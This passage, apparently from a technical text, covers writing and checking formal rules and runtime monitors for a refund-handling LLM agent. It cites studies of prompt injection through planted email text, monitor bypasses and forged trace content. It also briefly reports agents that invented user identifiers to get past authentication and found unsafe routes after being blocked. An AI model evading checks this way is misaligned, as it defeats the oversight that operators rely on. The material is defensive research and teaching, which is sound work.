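The monitors in the last section enforced their rules reliably, so most of the remaining risk was in the rules. A developer can write a specification by hand, have a model translate a written policy into one, have a model design one for the task, or extract one from recorded runs.

Any of these methods can produce a rule that is too strict, rejecting a sequence the shop wants to allow, or too loose, accepting one the shop wants to forbid. The first kind is easier to notice, because the agent gets stuck and customers complain. A rule that is too loose causes no error, so it may go unnoticed until someone reads the traces.

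### Deriving a grammar from tool signatures

A tool's signature lists the types of data it takes and returns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models*, point out that each rule of a grammar for tools can specify the input and output types of one call, and Formal-LLM's hand-written grammar works in much the same way. The refund agent's tools might have these signatures:

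| Tool | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `find_user` | Email | Customer |
| `get_order` | Number | Order |
| `refund` | Order | Receipt |
| `notify` | Receipt, Customer | Done |

The developer turns the table into a grammar by making each type a nonterminal and writing one rule per tool. Each rule replaces the tool's output type with the tool's name and inputs. The customer's message supplies the remaining values.

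- Done → `notify`(Receipt, Customer)
- Receipt → `refund`(Order)
- Order → `get_order`(Number)
- Customer → `find_user`(Email)
- Number → 4817
- Email → the address in the message

Starting from Done, the grammar generates exactly one plan: `notify(refund(get_order(4817)), find_user(email))`. The agent can't refund an order it never read, because only `get_order` produces an Order.

The rule for Order is too loose, though, because a program that evaluates the inputs from left to right would read the order and pay the refund before finding the customer. The signatures describe what data each tool needs, and `get_order` doesn't need a customer. The developer has to add the shop's policy by changing the rule to Order → `get_order`(Customer, Number), so that `find_user` must run first.

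The rule for Done is too strict because it takes a single receipt. If a lamp from order 4817 and a mirror from order 4820 both arrived broken, no plan can refund both. The five-state table in the first section has the same fault. The developer could let `notify` take a list of receipts, but the grammar would then accept two refunds for order 4817, because it doesn't compare order numbers. The shop wants at most one refund per order, and a monitor that stores the numbers of refunded orders can enforce that.

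Elkoussy and Perez also write AgentLTL's rules directly over typed tool signatures, to avoid translating them from ordinary language. For their benchmark, they generated the rules from one reference run per task. This suits tasks with a single correct procedure, but for other tasks, a rule that copies the exact order of one run will reject harmless alternatives.

### How accurately models translate instructions

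Most policies exist only as text, and few of the people who write them know temporal logic. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, measured how well current models translate robot commands. An instruction to visit street 5 without ever entering parking lot 2, for example, becomes

F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2

A translation counted as correct if it accepted exactly the same sequences as the reference formula. The table shows the percentage of correct translations.

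| Translator | Commands with new place names | New nested formulas | Commands for a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low setting) | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Schön and colleagues' classifier | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |

The two large models ran only once each. They did best on the rover's commands, which combine up to three requirements from eleven pattern families, and worst on nested formulas, such as an "until" rule inside a "whenever" rule.

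The classifier doesn't write formulas. For the first and third tests, it answers a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. Every output is therefore valid temporal logic. Its accuracy is the product of two probabilities:

accuracy = P(the questions can express the intended formula) × P(correct answers, if they can)

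On the first test, the questions could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas. Overall accuracy was 80.0%, so the classifier must have answered correctly in about 80.5% of those 674 cases. Every error was a valid formula with the wrong meaning, which no syntax check can catch.

Agent policies are usually less tidy than robot commands. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 requirements from real software documents, asked six models to translate each one five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. All six models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do better.

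Translating into the planning language PDDL seems to be much harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2% of such translations had the right meaning. The survey gives most of its main claims the lowest rating for certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

### An exception that forbids nothing

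One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allowed a manual override except under two conditions. GPT 5-mini translated it into an implication: if an automatic mode is active and neither condition holds, the override is permitted. The formula looks plausible but doesn't forbid the override when either condition holds.

The same mistake is easy to make with the shop rule "refunds are allowed except on final-sale items". The analogous formula is

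G(¬final_sale → refund_allowed)

An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. For a final-sale item the left side is false, so the formula is true whatever the agent does.

| Item | Is a refund allowed? | Formula | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | yes | satisfied | satisfied |
| ordinary | no | violated | violated |
| final sale | no | satisfied | satisfied |
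| final sale | yes | satisfied | violated |

The formula is too loose in the last row, the only case the exception was meant to cover. Adding G(final_sale → ¬refund_allowed) would fix it.

Only 17% of first attempts at the override requirement were correct, and four of the six models got it wrong in all five attempts. Taking the most common of several translations would therefore have selected a wrong formula for most models. Another difficult requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered only one of these two conditions.

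Across the whole study, 32 formulas omitted part of the requirement and 23 could be true even when the requirement was violated. In 29, the model defined a symbol badly. For instance, some models used unrelated symbols for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful", so a checker would accept a trace in which both were true. This fault is in the event mapping, and a correct formula can't fix it.

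### Checking a translation

To test a rule without reading its formula, a developer can write a few runs that the policy permits and a few that it forbids, then feed them to the automaton. The rule is too strict if the automaton rejects a permitted run and too loose if it accepts a forbidden one. A single run that refunds a final-sale item would expose the faulty exception. But the tests catch an error only if they include a run that triggers it. The ordinary tasks used to test Agent-C's translated rules didn't reveal that one rule let the agent open any customer's profile.

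A program can help find such cases. It can decide whether two translated formulas are equivalent and, if they aren't, produce a run that only one of them accepts. A person then only has to decide whether that run should be allowed. The comparison won't catch a mistake that both translations share.

The model's input can also include example runs. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) gave ChatGPT recorded traces and an English description, and asked for a formula that captured the behaviour.

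To help people review formulas, Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain which words of the requirement each part of the formula expressed. They also recommend a tool that draws a formula as a timeline, but they did not measure whether non-experts catch more errors with either aid. They describe an earlier tool, NL2Spec, that shows the translation of each phrase separately, so a person can correct one translation without rewriting the whole formula.

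If the model that wrote a formula also explains it, the explanation may repeat the model's misreading. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore uses a back-translator that never sees the policy. It translates a rule from Datalog, a logic programming language, into English, and the pipeline compares this description with the original requirement. The pipeline also numbers the requirements and links each one to its rules, which exposes requirements and rules that have no counterpart.

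The pipeline also compares the rules' verdicts on recorded runs with those of a model that reads the policy. The paper notes that this tests agreement with a model's reading of the policy, not with an independent human specification. A human specification can also be disputed. *U-Define* (2026), a planning system that translates users' constraints, compared 36 translations with versions written by its researchers, who warn that their versions reflect one interpretation. Whoever is responsible for the policy should therefore make the final check.

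### Grammars that a model selects for each request

A model can also write a temporary specification for each request. In Wang and colleagues' grammar prompting, the model first writes a small grammar, then an answer that follows it. An expert supplies the full grammar G. For each example answer y in the prompt, a program parses y and keeps only the rules of G used in the parse, which gives the smallest grammar that can produce y. The model imitates these examples by choosing a subset of G for the new request.

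Because the program can require every rule to come from G, the model can't make its grammar looser than the expert's, but it can make it too strict. For example, to add a meeting with Jean's manager to a calendar, the model needs the rule for the `FindManager` tool. If its small grammar leaves out that rule, the model can't write the correct command.

The choice of rules limited the method's accuracy. On calendar commands, OpenAI's Codex wrote 46.4% of programs correctly with ordinary prompting and 52.4% with grammar prompting. When the researchers supplied the ideal small grammar for each command, it wrote 83.6% correctly. The ideal grammar contains part of the answer, so no model could be expected to match that result without it.

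Wang and colleagues also used the method for planning, with GPT-3.5. The small grammar listed the actions that seemed relevant to a task, such as moving particular blocks, and the model wrote a plan from them. A classical search program then searched from that plan for a valid one, using only the listed actions. In some versions, it could also use combined actions, such as picking up a block and stacking it in one step. The table shows the percentage of ten tasks solved in each domain, averaged over three runs, with the number of search positions created in brackets.

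| Method | Blocks | Depot | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without a model | 100 (360) | 40 (18,047) | 100 (8,205) |
| Ordinary prompt, combined actions | 100 (850) | 40 (1,460) | 30 (4,003) |
| Grammar prompting, single actions | 100 (251) | 40 (15,033) | 100 (5,162) |
| Grammar prompting, combined actions | 100 (170) | 80 (2,917) | 90 (3,665) |

Using the model to select actions made the search smaller in every domain. With combined actions, it also doubled the success rate in Depot, but in Satellite it solved slightly fewer tasks than the search without a model. Wang and colleagues report that restricting the objects a plan can use sometimes hurt performance, as an overly strict grammar would. The results are mainly of historical interest because the tasks were so few and the model is so old.

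### State machines that a model designs

*MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) has a model design the whole state machine from a general description of a type of task. The model first defines the agents, each with a role and tools, and then the states, each with an instruction, an assigned agent and conditions in ordinary language for moving to other states. When the system runs, a separate model call checks the agent's output against these conditions. The system can then move on, return to an earlier state, or keep the agent in the same state and give it feedback.

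The first designs often failed because they had too many states. MetaAgent therefore asks a model, for each pair of states, whether their agents' roles are distinct enough to keep the states separate. If not, it merges the two states and starts again, until no pair can be merged.

The method was tested with GPT-4o on five machine-learning tasks and five small programs, such as a Snake game. The machine-learning score measures the quality of the trained model, and the software score is the share of checks that the finished programs passed.

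| System | Machine learning | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed system tested | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| MetaAgent | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| MetaAgent without merging | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| MetaAgent without returning to earlier states | 0.72 | 0.35 |

Returning to earlier states mattered most for software, because without it a tester that found a bug could not send the program back to the coder. The software result is based on only 20 checks, and MetaAgent passed 17 of them.

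The designer's ability also mattered. When GPT-3.5 designed the machine and GPT-4o ran it, the five machine-learning scores averaged 0.46. With the roles reversed, they averaged 0.31. (The paper prints lower averages, which don't match its individual scores.)

These machines organise work well but make poor safety rules, because the designer is told the task but not which sequences the shop forbids, and a model judges every transition. Merging states can also remove a restriction. In classical automata theory, two states can be merged only if exactly the same continuations are acceptable from both, so the machine still accepts the same sequences. MetaAgent instead decides which states to merge by comparing their roles. If it merged the refund agent's "Read order" and "Refund" states because one agent could do both jobs, the new state would permit both tools, and the agent could issue a refund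 without reading the order first.

### Learning a machine from recorded runs

Where an agent already has a long record of runs, a program can extract a machine from it without a model or a written policy. *Automata from Agent Traces* does this in four steps:

1. **Name the actions.** An event mapping turns each message into a symbol, such as the name of the tool it calls.
2. **Build a tree.** Every distinct beginning of a run becomes a state.
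3. **Merge.** All states that the same action leads to become one state.
4. **Filter.** The program drops a transition that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way to continue from its state.

Suppose the shop has 100 recorded runs. In 90, the agent calls `find_user`, `get_order`, `refund` and `notify`. In six, it reads two orders, pays a refund and does not notify the customer. In the other four, it skips `find_user` but otherwise follows the usual order. The tree has ten states, and merging reduces them to five.

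| Latest action | Next action, with number of times seen |
|---|---|
| none (start) | `find_user` 96, `get_order` 4 |
| `find_user` | `get_order` 96 |
| `get_order` | `refund` 100, `get_order` 6 |
| `refund` | `notify` 94 |
| `notify` | none |

The merged machine always has one state per distinct action plus a start state, so the machines for twelve public datasets with 6 to 42 distinct actions had 7 to 43 states. The program built each one in at most 110 milliseconds.

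The machine also accepts some runs that were not used to build it, such as one in which the agent reads five orders in a row. The paper measures how well a machine fits new runs by replay fitness, the share of a run's steps for which the machine has a transition. Average fitness on runs held back from training was at least 0.997 on every dataset. In τ²-bench, a single machine built from the runs of four models fitted each model's runs perfectly, so the tools and prompts seem to shape the order of actions more than the choice of model does.

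A machine that accepted everything would also have perfect fitness, so the paper tested the machines on altered runs from eight of the datasets. They rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. They did worst on runs with one action deleted, rejecting only 61 to 98% of them. This weakness matters for an agent that must authenticate customers, because the machine might accept a run that skips authentication.

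### Predicting failure

Replay fitness is almost useless for predicting whether a run will succeed. The paper measures prediction with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Fitness scored 0.5, the same as random guessing, because failed runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones.

The frequency of each transition is more informative. If C(q, a) is the number of times action a followed state q, and there are |A| distinct actions, the estimated probability is

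P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (Σ C(q, a′) + |A|)

where the sum covers all actions a′. The added 1 keeps unseen actions from getting a probability of zero. In the shop's machine, starting with `find_user` has a probability of 97/104, or 93%, and starting with `get_order` has a probability of 5/104, or 5%. The surprise of a step is −log₂ P, which is 0.1 bits for the usual start and 4.4 bits for the unusual one.

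The paper combined such surprise scores with other measurements for each state, including the error rate and message length, and trained a classifier on runs labelled as successes or failures. On held-out runs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.94 for τ²-bench's telecom tasks, 0.90 for WebArena's web tasks and 0.80 for the coding agent SWE-agent.

The machine accounts for only part of the performance. A simpler classifier for SWE-agent scored 0.813 with the machine's features and 0.793 with a full set of ordinary sequence features. The paper also used a rule based on the machine to flag failing SWE-agent runs about a third of the way through. The rule's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of failures caught, was 0.904. But 84% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

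### Usual behaviour and permitted behaviour

The shop's learned machine lets an agent begin with `get_order` because four agents did, and lets it stop after a refund because every state is an accept state. Both runs break the shop's rules. The program had only examples of what agents did, and violations in those examples weren't labeled.

Filtering out rare transitions doesn't solve this. The filter would have removed an unauthenticated reading of an order that occurred only once, but also a legitimate handover to a person that occurred only once. The developer can't assume that frequent behaviour is correct either. In nearly all its successful runs, Claude 3.7 broke τ²-bench's rule against combining a message with a tool call. A machine learned from those runs would treat the violation as normal and the correct behaviour as unusual, so learning only from successful runs would not help.

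More runs make the learned automaton a more complete record of the agent's behavior, but they don't bring it closer to the policy, because they reveal common violations as reliably as common permitted steps. If each of r transitions has probability at least p of occurring in any independent run, then (1/p) ln(r/δ) runs are enough to observe all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For SWE-agent's 51 transitions, with p = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 693 runs.

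A developer could read the learned machine and delete the forbidden transitions, which is feasible with 43 states or fewer. In the shop's example, deleting the transition from the start to `get_order` would force the agent to call `find_user` first. But each state records only the latest action. If the agent could also look up the refund policy at any time, the machine would be in the same state after that lookup whether or not the agent had found the customer, so it would have to allow `get_order` in both cases or forbid it in both. The three-state monitor from the last section avoids this problem because its states record whether authentication has happened.

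Recorded runs are more useful for testing a rule written from the policy. The developer can replay the runs through the rule and read the ones it rejects. Each rejected run is either a real violation or a sign that the rule is too strict. To find out whether the rule is too loose, someone who knows the policy also has to read a sample of the runs it accepts.

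## What the constraints guarantee and what they leave open

Token masks, state machines and monitors all offer the same kind of guarantee. If a program checks every step before it takes effect, every executed trace is allowed. This requires that all consequential actions pass through the monitor, the event mapping is faithful, the agent cannot alter the monitor's state, and the specification matches what its author meant.

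If the specification allows at least one run, the monitor ensures that the executed trace is always a viable prefix. The trace starts empty, and the empty trace is a viable prefix of any such specification. The monitor then lets a call run only if the trace with that call added is still a viable prefix. If the program also lets a run end only in an accept state, every run that ends normally is an accepted sequence.

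This argument requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if the model follows instructions hidden in a web page. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a version of it for agents that test websites for security flaws, with its core checked by the proof-checking program Lean. Lean confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The theorem does not cover effects that bypass the monitor or mistakes in writing the policy.

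A token mask easily meets most of the conditions while it is on, because every token comes from the sampler and the automaton reads the token's own characters. The conditions are harder to meet for tool calls, because their effects happen in other programs.

### Actions that bypass the monitor

Security engineers call the requirement that every action pass through the monitor "complete mediation". *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. If the refund agent also has a browser logged in to the payment provider, it can pay a customer without calling `refund`. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor on the host computer, where all the agent's input and output has to pass, because a monitor on the tool calls receives only the actions that the agent declares.

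But a monitor further from the tools may receive less detail. In an example by David and colleagues, the agent may send only GET and HEAD requests, which read a page without changing it. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can check which server the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET or a POST, which can submit data, so the check has to happen before encryption. The same applies to refund amounts, which a connection to the payment provider doesn't reveal.

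A correct rule can also fail when calls run at the same time. Suppose the model writes two `refund` calls for order 4817 in one turn, and the program checks both against a trace that contains no refund yet. Both calls pass, and the shop pays twice. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) explicitly assumes that the monitor decides one request at a time, so a program that receives parallel calls has to order them. The monitor's state then changes after the first refund, and the second call fails the check.

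### Events that leave something out

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses these conditions for monitors of ordinary programs. One of its examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the symbol for "send" covers every way a program can send a message, so someone has to find them all, including the obscure ones.

A tool can also do more than its name suggests. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs a script called `audit.py` while editing a document. The script also creates an unauthorized directory, which a later step deletes. The log shows only that the script ran, and the final state of the computer looks clean, so a check of both finds nothing wrong.

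Their evaluation system records the relevant parts of the computer's state throughout the run, which exposes the directory, but it doesn't intervene. To prevent the violation, a developer would also have to restrict what the script can do while it runs. In the shop, a `notify` tool that also added a $10 credit to the customer's account would cause the same problem, because the monitor would record the notification but not the payment.

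### What the monitor's state stands for

Schneider also requires isolation: the monitored program can't write to the automaton's variables. If the monitor kept its state in a file that the refund agent could edit, the agent could mark a customer as authenticated without calling `find_user`.

Isolation doesn't ensure that the state records enough. In one of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, approves her agent's reply to an email, and the approval permits the next outgoing message whatever it contains. An instruction hidden in the email makes the agent send private data first. The monitor allows that message, then blocks Alice's reply because the approval has been used. If the approval covers only the exact text that Alice saw, the monitor blocks any message with different text, including one that leaks private data. A customer's agreement to a $40 refund should likewise permit only a $40 refund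 to the agreed account.

Errors in writing rules break the last condition, and a policy can also be too vague to have one correct translation. David and colleagues start from the instruction to test all subdomains of example.com. It is unclear whether this includes a subdomain hosted by another company, or whether the agent may follow a redirect to example-corp.com. Whoever writes the formal version has to decide both questions, and may decide them differently than the client would.

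A specification can satisfy all four conditions and still be useless. Dongol notes that a monitor denying every call is trivially secure by his definition, so developers have to measure task completion separately. For the same reason, Agent-C's 100% conformance should be read together with its task-success figures.

### Rules that blocking can enforce

Some rules are beyond a monitor that can only stop a run, even when all the conditions hold. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule P, understood as the set of runs it allows, is a safety property if

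for every run σ outside P, some finite prefix σ′ of σ has no continuation in P.

Every violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. "Read the order before refunding it" is a safety property, because once the agent has refunded an unread order, no later call can make the trace acceptable.

"Every refund is followed by a notice" is different, because the agent can still satisfy it after the refund. When the agent proposes the refund, the monitor has no information about what the agent will do next. If it allows the refund, the agent may stop without sending a notice, but if it blocks the refund, it also prevents runs that would have followed the rule. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives this argument for agents with irreversible actions, using a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed.

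The monitor can still block a run from ending if the end of the run counts as an event. It can then enforce the rule "no run ends while a refund lacks its notice", which is a safety property because ending the run is itself the violation. This rule is weaker than the original because the agent may keep trying to finish until its budget runs out, or the server may crash, and the customer still gets no notice. For the same reason, the remaining failures of the gate that Zhang and colleagues tested were omissions.

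Even some safety properties can't be enforced by stopping the agent. A rule that the notice must follow within ten minutes has an identifiable moment of violation, but stopping the agent doesn't prevent the violation, because the clock keeps running. Schneider makes this point about a limit on how many seconds a user may have to wait for a resource. A limit on the number of steps would be enforceable, because the monitor can stop the agent from taking more steps.

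Some policies can't be judged from one trace. Suppose the shop wants the agent's reply to Sophia to be independent of Ethan's order. Testing this requires comparing the reply with the one Sophia would have received if Ethan's order had been different. Schneider's solution for such policies is to enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the developer wants. For example, the shop could use a finite-state monitor to stop the agent from reading Ethan's order during Sophia's conversation. This makes the reply independent of Ethan's order as long as no information about Ethan reaches the agent by another route.

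### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A monitor that can also suppress and insert actions is more powerful, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved. It can hold an action back while telling the program that the action succeeded, then carry it out once the rest of the sequence is acceptable. Databases treat transactions in a similar way. For the rule about refunds and notices, it would work like this:

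| The agent calls | The monitor | Calls carried out so far |
|---|---|---|
| `refund` | holds the call and reports success | none |
| `notify` | releases both calls in order | `refund`, `notify` |

If the agent stops after the first call, the shop pays nothing and the rule still holds. When every run ends, this kind of monitor can enforce any rule that a program can check on a finished trace, as long as the rule allows a run in which nothing happens.

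Agents that run indefinitely are harder to constrain. Suppose an agent pays refund 1, pays refund 2, sends notice 1, pays refund 3, sends notice 2, and so on forever. Every refund eventually gets its notice, but after the first call at least one notice is always outstanding. A monitor that holds back calls until all the notices are out would therefore hold back every call. Ligatti and colleagues show that their monitors can enforce a rule on endless runs if it is a "renewal property", meaning that an endless run is allowed exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. The notice rule is not a renewal property, because it allows this endless run but none of its prefixes after the first call.

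The method also requires that the monitor can hold back an action while the program continues as if it had happened. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply, which the monitor can't supply without sending the email. A refund has the same problem if the notice must include a receipt number that the payment provider returns.

Insertion is the better choice here. Once the payment has gone through, the program can send a standard notice without waiting for the model. A developer could also replace `refund` and `notify` with one tool that does both, so the agent can't request one without the other. If the payment succeeded but the message still failed, the tool would have to keep trying to send it.

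*Kairos* applies the idea of delaying actions to agents more generally. It keeps their effects in a staging area and checks them when the agent commits the work. The paper argues that a monitor that has to decide immediately must either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through, because it can't determine in advance what the user intended. Delaying the decision gives the monitor more evidence, but this only works for effects that can be postponed.

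### Combining finite-state rules

A real policy contains many rules, and the agent has to follow all of them. Schneider notes that several monitors can together enforce every rule if they run side by side and any of them can reject a step.

Two finite-state machines can also become one. Each state of the combined machine is a pair of states, one from each original, and each symbol moves both parts at once:

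δ((q₁, q₂), x) = (δ₁(q₁, x), δ₂(q₂, x))

Each state of the combined machine is a pair of states, one from each monitor, and it is an accept state if both parts are. The authentication monitor has three states, and a rule that allows at most one refund also needs three, for no refund, one refund and too many, so the combined machine has 3 × 3 = 9 states. Ten three-state rules give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, and thirty give about 200 trillion.

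Running ten machines side by side avoids this growth, because the program stores only ten current states. But checking the machines separately can miss conflicts between rules, as with the customer who had opted out of messages. In the combined machine, a program can find these conflicts by working backwards from the accept states and marking every state that can reach one. It then blocks any call that leads to an unmarked state.

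### Combining rules that need a stack

A context-free rule combines with a finite-state rule in almost the same way. The combined automaton tracks a pair of states and keeps the single stack. One pushdown automaton could therefore enforce both the authentication rule and the rule that the agent must close the chain of replacement orders before paying a refund. The combined rule is still context-free, so a program can still decide whether a prefix has an acceptable continuation.

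Two context-free rules may not combine into a context-free rule. Suppose an agent opens some orders (a), then closes orders (b), then files reports (c). One rule requires as many closings as openings, and another requires as many reports as closings:

| Rule | Grammar | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Closings match openings | S → XC, X → aXb \| ε, C → cC \| ε | aⁿbⁿcᵐ |
| Reports match closings | S → AY, A → aA \| ε, Y → bYc \| ε | aᵐbⁿcⁿ |

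A sequence that follows both rules has the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ, with equal numbers of all three. For example, aabbcc follows both rules, while aabbc follows only the rule about closings.

As noted in the section on plans, no context-free grammar describes this language. Any sufficiently long string in a context-free language contains two pieces, not both empty, that can be repeated together any number of times without leaving the language. Both pieces lie within a stretch of at most p symbols, where p depends on the grammar. In aᵖbᵖcᵖ, a stretch that short can't contain both an a and a c. Repeating the pieces therefore adds at least one kind of letter but never all three, so the numbers become unequal and the new string is not in the language.

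Two monitors, each with its own stack, can check a finished trace against two context-free rules, but they may be unable to determine whether an unfinished trace can still satisfy both. No program can determine this for every pair of context-free grammars, which follows from the undecidability of Post's correspondence problem.

Each numbered tile in the puzzle has one string on top and another below. The player must arrange tiles in a row, using each any number of times, so that the top and bottom strings spell the same word. For example, if tile 1 has "a" over "ab" and tile 2 has "ba" over "a", placing tile 1 before tile 2 spells "aba" in both rows.

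Any such puzzle translates into two grammars. One writes the top row followed by the tile numbers in reverse order, and the other does the same for the bottom row:

- Top row: S → aS1 | baS2 | a1 | ba2
- Bottom row: S → abS1 | aS2 | ab1 | a2

Both grammars generate aba21, which encodes the solution. For any set of tiles, the two grammars share a string exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No program can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists, so none can decide for every pair of grammars whether even the empty prefix has a continuation that satisfies both.

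Rule languages for agents can have a similar limit. Ray considers rules with two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. No program can decide, for every set of such rules, whether the rules would ever block anything. The question becomes decidable if the counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed limits, and the parts of the specification stay separate. Rules restricted in this way can still require authentication before access or limit each customer's daily refunds. A developer who wants to check rules for conflicts in advance should therefore prefer running totals to balances, and give at most one rule an unlimited stack.

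### When a limit cuts off a legal sequence

A run may end before the agent can complete a viable prefix. In the first section's example, a limit of four calls left none for `notify`.

A program can prevent this by computing r(q), the smallest number of calls needed to reach an accept state from state q. For the shop's table:

| State | r(q) |
|---|---|
| Start | 2 |
| Identified | 1 |
| Order read | 0 |
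| Refunded | 1 |
| Notified | 0 |

The program then allows a call only if the next state's r is no more than the number of calls left afterwards. After `find_user`, `get_order`, `get_order`, one call remains. A refund would lead to a state with r = 1 and leave zero calls, so the program blocks it. The run can end legally in "Order read", although someone still has to refund the customer.

Token limits can also leave a call incomplete. A JSON call cut off halfway through is a viable prefix but not a valid call, and the program must not run it. With a pushdown automaton, the program can calculate the minimum length needed to finish the call by adding the lengths of the shortest strings that the symbols on the stack can produce. In the grammar S → aSb, for example, three unmatched a's require at least three b's. If the program reserves enough tokens for this ending, the brackets always close,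 but an explanation inside them may still stop mid-sentence.

### A replay of recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how well temporal rules detect attacks by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor. The first benchmark, AgentDojo, tests whether text planted in an agent's data, such as an email, can make the agent carry out an attacker's task. The second, STAC, contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but lead to a harmful final step.

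They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. The payment rule is G(payment → O approval), where O means "at some earlier point". A program sorted the tools into these types by keywords in their names. The AgentDojo results are for GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

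| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

Two other monitoring programs flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly, so a software error in MonPoly is unlikely to explain the result. The false alarms are the larger problem. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs. Blocking every flagged call would make a banking agent nearly useless, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for selecting runs for human review.

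The rule "No payment without an earlier approval" flags every payment in the recorded AgentDojo runs because those runs contain no approvals. The user sends only one message, which sets the task, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools records an approval. Although the rule is written to depend on earlier steps, on these runs it gives the same result as checking only whether an action is a payment. Approvals are also rare in STAC, where the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains.

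Approvals are common when the user takes part. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't measure how many attacks the rules would catch. A fair test would need a benchmark with both user approvals and labeled attacks.

The event mapping also affected the results. Its keywords gave the right type for 47 of 54 hand-labelled tool names. An early version treated some unrelated tools as approvals because their names contained the letters "ack". Fixing this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%.

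Checking history was more useful when the trace contained that history. For bank transfers, the researchers replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient hasn't appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of ordinary banking runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because they come from only 25 runs, but in 700 ordinary banking runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

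Forged content in the trace can defeat this rule by making an unknown recipient look familiar. The fix is to trust a recipient only if it comes from the result of a lookup the agent itself requested. This stopped all the forgeries tested without changing detection or false alarms, but it would not help if an attacker controlled the lookup tool.

A replay also can't show what an agent does after a monitor blocks it, so the share of recorded attacks that a monitor flags doesn't measure the share it would prevent. Ray ran a small agent on AgentDojo tasks with and without a gate that used a language model as its judge. In 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it, so blocking a call can lead the agent into a different violation. The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes agents that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks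 and found other unsafe routes after a block.

### A refund that every rule accepts

Suppose order 4817 contained a lamp for $40 and a mirror for $90, and the customer writes that the lamp arrived broken. The agent produces this trace:

| Step | Content | Why the constraints accept it |
|---|---|---|
| `find_user` | returns the customer who owns order 4817 | the run may start with this call |
| `get_order` | lists the lamp, the mirror and the customer's credit card | the order's owner has authenticated |
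| Thought | "The mirror arrived broken, so I should refund $90." | a Thought may follow an Observation |
| `refund` | order 4817, $90, `item_missing`, credit card | the JSON is valid, the agent has read the order, this is its first refund, and $90 is less than the total |
| `notify` | tells the customer about the $90 refund | a notice has to follow the refund |

All four conditions of the guarantee can hold here: every call passes through the monitor, each symbol matches what the tool did, the agent never touches the monitor's state, and each rule means what its author intended. But the shop has still paid $50 too much. The Thought names the wrong item, and the reason code is for a missing item, although the customer said it was broken.

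More detailed rules would catch some of this. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses short Python checks that compare a call's arguments with the database. It reports that they can raise task success as well as safety, because they stop a wrong change before it makes the task impossible to complete. The shop could require each refund to name an item and match its price. This would prevent a $90 refund for the lamp but still allow one for the mirror. The database contains both prices, but only the customer's message says which item was damaged.

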